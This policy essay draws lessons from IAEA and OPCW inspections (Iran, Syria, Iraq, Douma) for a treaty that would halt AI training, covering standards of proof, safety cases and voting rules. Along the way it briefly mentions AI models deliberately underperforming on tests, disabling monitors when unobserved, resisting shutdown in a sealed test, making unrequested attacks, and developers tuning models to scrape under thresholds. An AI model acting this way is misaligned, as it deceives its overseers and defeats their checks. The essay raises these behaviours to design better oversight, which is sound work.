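Under the IAEA's statute, the word "non-compliance" starts a process that leads to the Security Council, and by 2003 everyone involved in the Iranian case knew it. The agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote of "breaches" and "failures" instead. His lawyers advised him that the terms meant the same thing and that he could choose. ElBaradei said he didn't want to prejudge the Board's decision. Findlay reports that ElBaradei's sympathisers said he was buying time for diplomacy to avoid a repeat of the invasion of Iraq. Peter Jenkins, who represented Britain on the Board, said ElBaradei "made no secret" of wanting to keep its members from reporting Iran.

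One argument for leaving the decision to governments was that testers become less candid when their words have automatic consequences. ElBaradei's choice of words supports that argument. He was an experienced official with a good technical staff, and he was trying to avoid only a referral to another body. The head of an AI institute would be under much more pressure to avoid the term "loss of control".

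Findlay approves of the resulting practice, in which the IAEA's staff report what they found and the Board takes responsibility for the label. A halt treaty could do the same. Testers would fill in a fixed form with the same measurements for every model, and someone else would decide whether the results meet the treaty's condition. The fixed form would make it harder to soften a finding through word choice.

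### South Korea's experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77%, close to weapons grade. It also admitted that it had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern that November but made no finding of non-compliance. The Board treated Egypt, which had also failed to declare some of its work, the same way.

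There were decent reasons for leniency, as the quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated. Carlson blames both countries' failures on poor training and weak national regulators. But South Korea was also an American ally, and Iran used the inconsistency to its advantage, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. A 2016 post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, accused the IAEA of singling Iran out.

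If an AI deciding body excused a small incident at an American company and then halted a Chinese company over something larger, China would make the same complaint, even if both decisions were right. It would help if the body published its reasons whenever it decided not to make a finding. The Board issued a statement on South Korea, but it set no general rule for how small a breach must be for the Board to excuse it.

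The IAEA had handled an earlier problem better. In 1981 its Director General told the Board that he could no longer verify the use of fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan, but made clear that he wasn't accusing either country of a breach. Both governments came under political pressure and agreed to extra safeguards. An AI institute that lost the ability to monitor a training run could likewise report that it can no longer vouch for the run, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

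Countries also need a procedure for ending a finding of non-compliance. Nobody had settled in advance whether the Board or the Director General should certify that Iraq had returned to compliance. In March 2010 the Director General sent the Security Council a favourable letter, and that December the Council lifted the last weapons-related sanctions. This was more than 19 years after the finding and more than seven after the invasion that removed Saddam Hussein. Treaty proposals for AI are similarly vague about how a halt would end, and even a few months' wait would be hard on a company that wants to restart a model.

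### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) mostly concerned old activities. Inspectors had found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared, and concluded that the sites were part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had not explained where the material went. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and found that the agency could not verify that Iran had kept its material out of weapons. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

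Iran replied the same day by announcing a new enrichment site, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The finding almost certainly didn't cause the attack, since Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations the previous November. But the timing let Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of helping to justify the attack.

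The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published the text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, reports that Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, and that Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November, the day the Board passed another critical resolution. The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A new war began on 28 February 2026.

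On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and said that the war made safe access to the sites "materially impossible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American attempt to extend the mandate of the experts who monitored UN sanctions on Iran (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

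Governments disagree on whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. Britain, France, Germany and the United States say that the sanctions came back automatically in 2025 under a clause of the nuclear deal. Russia and China say that the Europeans had no right to use the clause. The United States now plans its own monitoring panel outside the Security Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). A halt treaty could lead to a similar dispute, with some members believing that a halt was in force while others continued training. To prevent that, the treaty would have to name one official whose dated notice starts the halt.

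The Council met on Iran on 27 October despite Russian and Chinese objections, and took no action. In its November report, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Its current Director General, Rafael Grossi, said on 18 November that it had been unable to track the stock for about 18 months. Iran will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

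The IAEA knew far more about Iran's uranium before its formal finding against Iran than it does now, mostly because of the bombing and Iran's response to it. But a deciding body for AI should expect a government to cut off testers after an adverse finding, which is when the other members most need information. The treaty would have to specify what happens then, for example that the halt stays in place for as long as the testers are shut out.

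### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Reports of new attacks soon followed, and in 2014 the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. The mission had no authority to say who had used them.

In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. It then investigated Khan Shaykhun, where sarin had killed more than 80 people in April 2017. On 24 October, two days before the report was due, Russia vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate. The team concluded in its report that the Syrian government was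 responsible. Russia vetoed two more attempts at renewal in November, and the team closed.

Russia accepted the investigation in 2015 and ended it when the findings went against its ally, Syria. It could do so without disputing the evidence in detail, because the Security Council had to renew the team's mandate every year. The deciding body in a halt treaty should therefore be permanent. If members had to renew it every year, any member with a veto could block the renewal after an unwelcome finding.

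At a special session on 27 June 2018, the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Russia argued that only the Security Council could do this. The new team's first report, in April 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had refused to let the team in, so the investigators relied on samples, munition fragments, interviews and other evidence they could get from outside the country. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

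The penalty came four years after the attacks and was mild. Bashar al-Assad's government never accounted for the weapons. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors back in. In Syria, as in Romania, the facts became known because the government changed. The OPCW's findings may still be useful as evidence in criminal trials, but they didn't stop Assad's government from keeping weapons while it had a protector on the Council.

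### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, near Damascus. Two gas cylinders lay at the scene, one on a roof and one on a bed. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed sites in the country a week later, as the OPCW's fact-finders were arriving. In March 2019 the fact-finders reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

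In May 2019, somebody leaked an engineering assessment of the 2018 attack in Douma, Syria, by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He thought the cylinders found there were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that the attack was staged. A second inspector complained that managers had rewritten an earlier draft of the OPCW's report on Douma. Russia and Syria have cited both men ever since. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that the two had mishandled confidential information. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said they could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views.

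Arias also explained why the mission had left the assessment out. Saying that a cylinder fell from an aircraft would have implied who was responsible, since only the government side had aircraft there, and the fact-finders had no mandate to assign blame. That is a reasonable reading of the rules, but it meant that the OPCW's report didn't address the question most people were asking, and the public learned about the disagreement from a leak. In January 2023 the OPCW team that does assign blame found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 identified people. Its report gave much fuller reasoning, but it came nearly five years after the attack, and few people who had taken a side changed their minds.

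Loss-of-control findings would divide experts far more than the physics of a falling cylinder did. A team of testers will include someone who thinks the model is harmless and someone who thinks the team has understated the danger. The treaty should let testers publish signed dissents alongside the main report, with dangerous details removed. Governments that want to ignore the finding would quote these dissents, but they would also quote leaked ones, which would come without a reply from the majority.

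### Laboratories that have to pass tests

The OPCW's use of outside laboratories has worked better than its politics. To qualify, a laboratory must earn the top grade in at least two of three consecutive tests and at least the second-best grade in the other. The organisers send out samples containing traces of relevant chemicals, and each laboratory has 15 days to identify them and document its evidence. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails, however many others it correctly identifies. Laboratories in the United States, Russia and China have all qualified.

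When inspectors bring back samples, the OPCW's own laboratory divides them up and mixes in control samples, some clean and some containing a chemical it has added, before sending them to outside laboratories. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug, in the British samples. The OPCW replied that its staff had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the laboratory's work. It could answer quickly because the procedure was routine.

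AI institutes could take similar tests. The organisers would train a set of models and plant faults in some of them, such as a hidden ability or a habit of disabling monitors when nobody seems to be watching. Each institute would have to find the faults without reporting any in the other models. Only institutes that passed would supply evidence for trigger findings. Institutes could also mix test models into real investigations, so that testers would not know which models were tests.

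UK AISI's testers couldn't reliably spot the models trained to underperform in its sandbagging game, so most or all of the institutes might fail a similar test today. It would be better to learn that before a treaty gives them power. Passing would also prove less than it does for a chemist, because sarin is always the same molecule, while a dangerous tendency that arises by accident in training may look nothing like one planted for a test.

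### The inspectors in Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspectors returned for the first time in four years. ElBaradei's staff looked for nuclear work. A separate UN body under Blix, who had left the IAEA by then, looked for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. It carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites.

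ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March 2003 that, after three months of intrusive inspections, his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also reported that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix was more equivocal. He had criticised Iraq in January for not genuinely accepting disarmament, and he reported that some old stocks were still unaccounted for, though he warned against concluding that they existed. He said the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later. The Americans then searched Iraq themselves and found no stockpiles.

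The inspectors were closer to the truth than the US intelligence services, but their findings did not prevent the war. Findlay writes that this failure affected ElBaradei deeply. Blix's careful wording was part of the problem, since a government set on war could read "unaccounted for" as a sign of guilt. But he reported what he knew, and a more reassuring report would have gone beyond the evidence.

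Iraq is a warning that governments may disregard a reassuring finding under a halt treaty. Suppose the deciding body examined a Chinese model and found no sign of approaching loss of control, but the American government didn't believe it because of its own intelligence. The treaty could not stop the United States from acting on its own. Findings have the most influence on governments that haven't made up their minds, and there may be few of those in a dispute about a rival's AI.

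### How far the comparison holds

All of these inspectors checked whether a government had broken a rule. They could count things such as grams of plutonium, centrifuges or gas cylinders, and most of what they investigated had already happened. A trigger finding would be a forecast that people may soon be unable to control an AI system. That danger could exist even if every company and government had obeyed every rule.

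A finding that an AI model is becoming dangerous might be easier for a government to accept than a finding that the government lied, because it is less of an accusation. The Romanian and Libyan nuclear cases went smoothly partly because the IAEA's Board of Governors could treat the breach as a problem that the government was helping to solve. But governments mostly resist the cost of a finding, and a halt would cost a country's leading AI company about as much whether or not anyone was at fault.

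The bigger difficulty is that nobody could check a forecast that people would lose control of a model if a halt prevented it. The search of Iraq after the invasion settled who had been right, and ElBaradei's reputation rose as a result. After a successful halt, nobody could show what would have happened without it, so critics could always call it a false alarm. The deciding body could build a reputation for being right mainly through forecasts of smaller things, such as how a new model will behave in tests.

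Nuclear inspection involves some forecasting. Iran's enriched uranium worries governments mainly because of what Iran could do with it, and Grossi was describing a capability when he estimated that the stock was enough for as many as ten bombs. But he based that estimate on a known physical quantity, the amount of uranium a bomb needs. No one has an equivalent for AI, and METR's time horizons and UK AISI's hacking scores are far from being one.

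The record also looks better than it should because the accused had no veto in the Security Council. The IAEA's Board has made findings against Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, and the OPCW's investigators blamed the Syrian government and the Islamic State group. Even in these cases, the states with a veto often could not agree to act. A halt treaty would mostly cover models from the United States and China, which both have a veto. The closest inspectors have come to contradicting a permanent member on a matter it cared about was over Iraq in 2003.

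The comparison fits better once a halt has begun. Inspectors would then have a clear rule, that certain training must stop, and countable things to inspect: chips, electricity use, data centres and logs of how much computation each one ran. A government that kept a secret cluster running would be hiding something physical, much as Iran did with its undeclared sites. An agency modelled on the IAEA could carry out these inspections with methods that exist or nearly exist. But an agency that could check whether training had stopped would not necessarily know when to stop it.

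## How much proof a halt should need

A deciding body can stop training that was safe, which is a false alarm, or let training continue when people are about to lose control of the model, which is a missed alarm. Raising the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the body acts, makes false alarms rarer but missed alarms more common. A body that waits until it is nearly certain will often be too late to stop a dangerous model, while one that acts on any suspicion will often stop safe ones.

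### A rule for when to stop

Call the cost of a false alarm C. It includes medicines that arrive later, idle data centres and whatever else a needless halt takes from people. Call the cost of a missed alarm L, which is how much worse off everyone is because nobody halted. If p is the probability that the danger is real, halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since a halt is a mistake only if the model was safe. Continuing has an expected cost of p × L. Halting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

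p > C / (C + L)

The probability of danger needed to justify a halt depends only on how bad a needless halt is relative to a missed alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, roughly the standard in civil courts. A criminal court that thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one should be about 91% sure before convicting. In a halt treaty, a missed alarm is the worse error, so the threshold is far below 50%.

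For people who count every future generation in L, the line is close to zero, so almost any doubt would justify a halt. But C can also include catastrophes, such as a pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented. Governments are unlikely to agree on L in the abstract, but for a treaty they only have to agree on the line.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured their equivalents for loss of control. Suppose losing control would be 100 times as bad as a year's halt. The halt would have cost something too, so L is 99 times C and the line is 1%. Before any testing, experts put the chance that a model of this kind is dangerous at 5% (this starting estimate is called a prior). A test raises the alarm for 70% of dangerous models and for 10% of safe ones. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

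| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Of the 130 models that set off the alarm, 35 are dangerous, so an alarm raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 27%. Of the 870 with a clean result, 15 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the probability only to about 1.7%, which is still above the threshold for a halt. The body should therefore halt the model whatever the test finds, so it has no reason to run the test.

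A clean result would clear a model only if the test caught more than about 83% of dangerous models. With the test that catches 70% of them, the result affects the decision only if the prior probability that a model is dangerous is between about 0.14% and 2.9%.

Real priors vary much more than that. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has put it below 0.01%. These figures are for AI as a whole, not for one training run, so they can't be used directly in the rule. But they show how little a mediocre test would achieve. Someone who starts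 at 10% is still at 3.6% after a clean result, and someone who starts at 0.01% reaches only 0.07% after an alarm, so both would correctly ignore the test.

Argument alone may not settle the disagreement. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we don't yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

### Short halts need less proof

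If the cost of a halt is proportional to its length, a six-week halt costs about 0.12C, where C is the cost of a year-long halt. Suppose testers use the six weeks to run a better test that finds half of the dangerous models, and the halt continues for those models. The six-week halt is worth its cost if the probability of danger is above about 0.23%, roughly a quarter of the threshold for a year-long halt.

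The saving depends on the testers having something ready to run during the pause. Otherwise six weeks only postpone the danger, since building a new test can take much longer. Shortening a pause also doesn't reduce its cost quite in proportion, because a developer has to keep paying for idle chips and needs time to restart. Practice would help with the restart, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would make each member regularly test its plans for stopping a training run. A halt also costs each developer less if it binds rivals too.

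Even short delays are hard for companies to accept. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build successors, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself had proposed. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, Reuters sees the gap as a sign of investor pressure for profitable new models. Amodei says the wait may get longer.

A treaty could set two standards of proof, as criminal law does. An American police officer can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause for an arrest. Under the treaty, a modest concern could start a six-week pause. The pause would lapse unless the evidence by then met the standard for a long halt. Without that rule, repeated six-week pauses could add up to a year-long halt that never met that standard.

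### Who has to prove it

When evidence is thin, the burden of proof determines whether training continues. If those who want a halt bear the burden, training continues until someone shows danger, whereas a developer who bears it must show safety before training can proceed. The outline by Scholefield and colleagues leaves open who bears the burden.

Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet and would settle for broader risk assessments meant to keep the danger below some level. Their draft treaty is stricter, since its moratorium lifts only if an international agency has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build human-level AI.

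Miotti no longer wants to wait for evidence about particular models. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down would do nothing about the threat and that governments must prohibit superintelligence outright. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to do that in September 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti wants governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

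The researcher Luca Righetti assumes the opposite burden of proof, according to Scholefield and colleagues. He expects policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, so he wants tests that would leave them in no doubt. Today's tests are often too easy for this. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone make a bioweapon, but one that can may still be no use to an amateur in a laboratory. His example of a convincing test is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. He recommends starting from a demonstration like that and working backwards to a practical test. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, whose blog published his essay, summarise it as a call to spend less time proving that today's AIs are safe and more time working out whether future ones are dangerous.

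Righetti's argument fits the arithmetic well. Suppose a hard test catches only 30% of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for just one safe model in 1,000. An alarm could persuade a sceptic, raising their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 0.01% to about 2.9%, above the 1% line. A clean result would do little to reassure someone who starts at 5%, because their estimate would only fall to 3.6%. A treaty should therefore also use a test that misses almost no dangerous models, even if it often raises false alarms, so that a clean result can reassure worried people.

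To test convincingly for loss of control, an institute might run a model in a sealed copy of its developer's systems, with the real monitors on, and see whether it keeps itself running after staff try to shut it down. If the model did so repeatedly and a second institute got the same result, few ministers could dismiss the finding. But a model that could do this might be close to doing it outside the copy, so more convincing tests are likely to give later warnings.

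The rule also suggests who should bear the burden of proof. In the invented example, the prior is already above the threshold for a halt, so the developer has to provide evidence at least 5.2 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the prior were 0.1%, those who want a halt would have to provide evidence about ten times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Miotti and Righetti presumably disagree partly about how dangerous these systems are to begin with.

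One practical reason to lean towards putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer has the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. METR gave the figure "with substantial uncertainty", and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind it because that evidence might help competitors. In court, if one side withholds a document without a good reason, a judge may infer that the document would have hurt that side's case. A deciding body could do the same, as long as it could first offer to read the document in confidence.

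### Safety cases in practice

Other industries put the burden of proof on the operator through the safety case, the structured argument that Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes demand. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. An operator there can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case.

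The method is much less mature for AI, and Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe it as early-stage in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. A developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't use the ability it has. Only the first argument was reasonably well developed in 2024, and Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. UK AISI's published template for hacking uses the first argument, which would be very hard to make for OpenAI's Astra models because they got through the Zero Energy network.

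An argument from inability also depends on two premises set out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), and both look doubtful. The first is that a model probably can't do harm with an ability it doesn't show in tests, but models can deliberately underperform. The second is that testers will see warning signs before a dangerous ability arrives, but the jump in scores on Zero Energy came without warning.

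Companies also leave out the number that matters most to the decision rule, which is the chance of failing to detect a dangerous ability. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) reviewed five companies' public safety frameworks and found that they almost never gave it. In the invented example that chance was 30%, and it had to be below about 17% to justify letting training continue. MIRI wants frontier training banned, so it has an obvious interest in the criticism, but it is fair to ask companies for this number whatever one's prior.

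Safety cases can also fail in industries that have used them for decades. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws lessons for AI from systems such as aircraft flight control. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. A company that believes in its model could easily do the same. The treaty could fund a second team to write the case against the model.

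If a treaty required a finished safety case today, frontier training would stop. Some of its supporters would welcome that, but governments would sign such a treaty only if they intended to stop training. American nuclear law offers a compromise. The regulator could license construction of a plant with safety questions still open, provided it had "reasonable assurance" that the company would answer them before the plant was complete. A developer could likewise begin pretraining with a list of open questions and a date for answering each, and would have to stop if it missed a date.

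### Would the November letter have started a halt?

de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. Whether those words would start a halt depends on the standard.

| Standard | Who must supply the evidence | Would the letter have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW investigators: "reasonable grounds" to believe | The investigators | Doubtful, since the directors stress how unsure they are |
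| IAEA Board: "not able to verify" | In practice, the inspected country | Probably, because of what the directors wrote about safety techniques |
| US nuclear licensing: "reasonable assurance" of safety | The company | Yes, since nobody could give the assurance |
| The invented 1% line | Anyone who has it | Almost certainly |

"Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard of proof for international fact-finders. It is lower than a criminal court's standard, but the OPCW applies it to events that have already happened. An earlier joint OPCW-UN team graded its evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming. It would be hard to support a forecast about AI with evidence of even the lowest grade.

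The letter's doubts about present safety techniques, which The Straits Times quoted, matter more if developers must prove safety. Under that standard, "no reliable evidence" of safety is enough to stop them from building much more capable systems.

Whatever the standard of proof, the letter could not trigger a treaty that pauses one offending model, because it is about the course of the whole field and names no model. The directors were writing to inform a prime minister, and they would surely have written differently if their words had legal force.

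"Could" is also a poor word for a trigger, since it is true of anything with a probability above zero. The IPCC defines its terms numerically, so that "very unlikely", for example, means a probability of 10% or less. Under the hypothetical 1% threshold, a government should sometimes halt training over something its scientists correctly call very unlikely. Most ministers would find that hard to defend in public, so the treaty should ask testers for numerical probabilities.

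Testers could give a range of probabilities for loss of control within, say, a year if training continues, since they can't give a credible single figure. If the whole range were above the treaty's threshold, the halt would start. If the range included the threshold, training would pause briefly while testers gathered more evidence. If the whole range were below the threshold, training would go on. A nervous institute could make its range so wide that it always included the threshold, so someone would have to track how often its ranges turned out to be right on smaller forecasts.

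### A fixed line or a judge

Under MIRI's flat ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, inspectors count computation, no expert has to choose between "near" and "significant", and a company knows before it starts whether a run is legal. Limits that depend on judgment tend not to hold once somebody reaches them. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a forum post about AI "red lines", complains that when a dangerous ability arrives, people argue over definitions after deployment. The same could easily happen with recursive self-improvement. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asks how to tell it apart from routine AI development at all.

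A compute limit is also a crude test. Every frontier model is above 10^24 FLOP, dangerous or not, so crossing the limit doesn't show which ones are dangerous. A flat ban makes sense if the prior is already high enough to justify a halt, as MIRI believes. It would also be the right policy in the invented example, because the 70% test can't clear any model. A conditional treaty with weak tests and cautious governments would halt about as much training as a flat ban. Anyone who prefers the conditional treaty because it lets training continue needs either a lower prior or better tests.

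Fixed limits also go out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, in the year between reviews under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, developers could become able to reach the same ability with little more than a third of the operations. Their draft calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" for this reason. Somebody has to decide how far to lower the limit, so the treaty still needs a judge, though one who rules once a year and never has to accuse a particular company.

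Judges have the opposite weakness, because they lose trust when they raise false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms, close to the 73% in the invented example. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people where false alarms were more common, with expected deaths 12 to 29% higher for each one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate. The problem would be worse for a halt treaty, because people can see whether a tornado came but often couldn't tell whether a halt had been needed.

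The rule can account for lost trust by including it in C. Suppose each false alarm makes governments a tenth less likely to obey the next alarm, and the next alarm has a 27% chance of being real. That adds about 2.7 times its original value to C and raises the line from 1% to about 3.6%. Concern about trust therefore supports a higher standard of proof. It also makes the test worth running, because a clean result, at 1.7%, would now clear the model.

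The best compromise is probably to set thresholds for behaviour that testers can count. For example, a treaty that paused any model making unrequested attacks in more than 20% of UK AISI's simulated runs would have stopped GPT-6 Astra without anyone having to give an opinion about loss of control. Developers would then train their models to score 19%, possibly without removing the cause, so testers would have to keep changing the scenarios. A compute threshold could still determine when the burden of proof shifts to the developer.

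### Measuring the tests

Much of this argument depends on the share of dangerous models that the institutes' tests catch. Institutes could measure this now by running trials with planted faults, modelled on the OPCW's laboratory tests. In the invented example, a clean result counts only if the test catches more than 83% of dangerous models. If testers found 17 planted faults in a row, they could be about 95% confident that the test met that threshold, at least for faults like the planted ones.

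Governments would also have to state publicly what risk limit they accept, because some limits are too strict for any test to confirm. Otto Barten suggested a yearly risk of no more than 0.002%. With a 5% prior and the same false-alarm rate, a clean result would clear a model only if the test caught about 99.97% of dangerous models, and testers would need almost 9,000 successes in a row to show that it did. A government that chose this limit would in effect be imposing a ban until someone found better evidence than testing.

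The priors are harder to settle, but before a large training run begins, people who disagree about them could each write down which test results would change their minds. If the sceptics named a result and it then occurred, they would be especially persuasive advocates of a halt. If they couldn't name one, the deciding body would know not to wait for their agreement.

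## Votes, vetoes and appeals

Competent institutes could test the same model and disagree about it, so a halt treaty needs a rule for turning their findings into one decision. The rule matters most when they can't agree, because a government that prefers the default outcome then only has to prevent agreement. It might do this to protect its own company if training continues by default, or to hold back a rival if training stops by default.

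### How existing bodies vote

| Decision | What it takes | Does the accused country vote? | What the rule makes easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board finds non-compliance | A majority of members present and voting | Yes, if it has a seat | Acting, when many members abstain |
| OPCW inspects a site at a member's request | Nothing, unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours | No | Acting |
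| On-site inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 votes within 96 hours | No | Blocking at the start, continuing later |
| Security Council imposes sanctions | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Yes, if it has a seat | Blocking |
| UN sanctions on Iran return | One complaint, unless the Council votes within 30 days to keep them lifted | Iran had no seat | Acting |

Abstentions don't count under the IAEA's statute, so its Board can act with fewer than half of its members in favour, as it did over Syria in 2011, when 17 of the 35 governments supported the finding. If the Board needed the same share of its whole membership as the test-ban treaty requires, it would need 21 votes, and the findings against Syria in 2011 and Iran in June 2025 would both have failed. Many governments abstain to avoid offending either side, which under the IAEA's rule helps those who want to act. Iran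 International reported that before a vote in November 2024, Iran's foreign minister phoned his counterparts in six countries on the Board and urged them to block a Western resolution. It passed with 19 votes in favour, 3 against and 12 abstentions.

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Arms controllers call this a "red light" procedure because the inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither country involved can vote.

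By April 2018, 21 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection of another. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the countries that bombed Syria that month, in response to a reported chemical attack in Douma, should have requested one instead. Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused country will demand an inspection in return. A halt treaty should therefore let testers at AI safety institutes request inspections, so that no government has to accuse another.

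The test-ban treaty has a "green light" procedure, in which an inspection cannot begin until 30 council members approve it. China wanted a two-thirds majority, and 30 votes was a compromise with the United States. Once an inspection has begun, the inspectors report on their progress within 25 days and carry on unless a majority of the whole council votes within 72 hours to stop them (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. It still needs ratification by countries including China and the United States.

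Permanent members of the Security Council can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, and this distinction decided the outcome of two votes on Iran in September 2026. On 10 September Russia tried to prevent a meeting about the sanctions, but the Council adopted its agenda by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Guinee360's *Nucléaire iranien* (2026). A week later the American draft on monitoring the sanctions received the same tally but failed, because the votes of Russia and China counted as vetoes. A halt treaty should list which decisions are procedural, or a government that is losing a vote will claim that the question is substantive.

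### The reversed veto

The UN Security Council ended its earlier sanctions on Iran as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new ones. To prevent this, *Resolution 2231* (2015) let any state in the deal notify the Council of "significant non-performance". Unless the Council then passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, all the old sanctions would return automatically. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions alone by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could veto their return.

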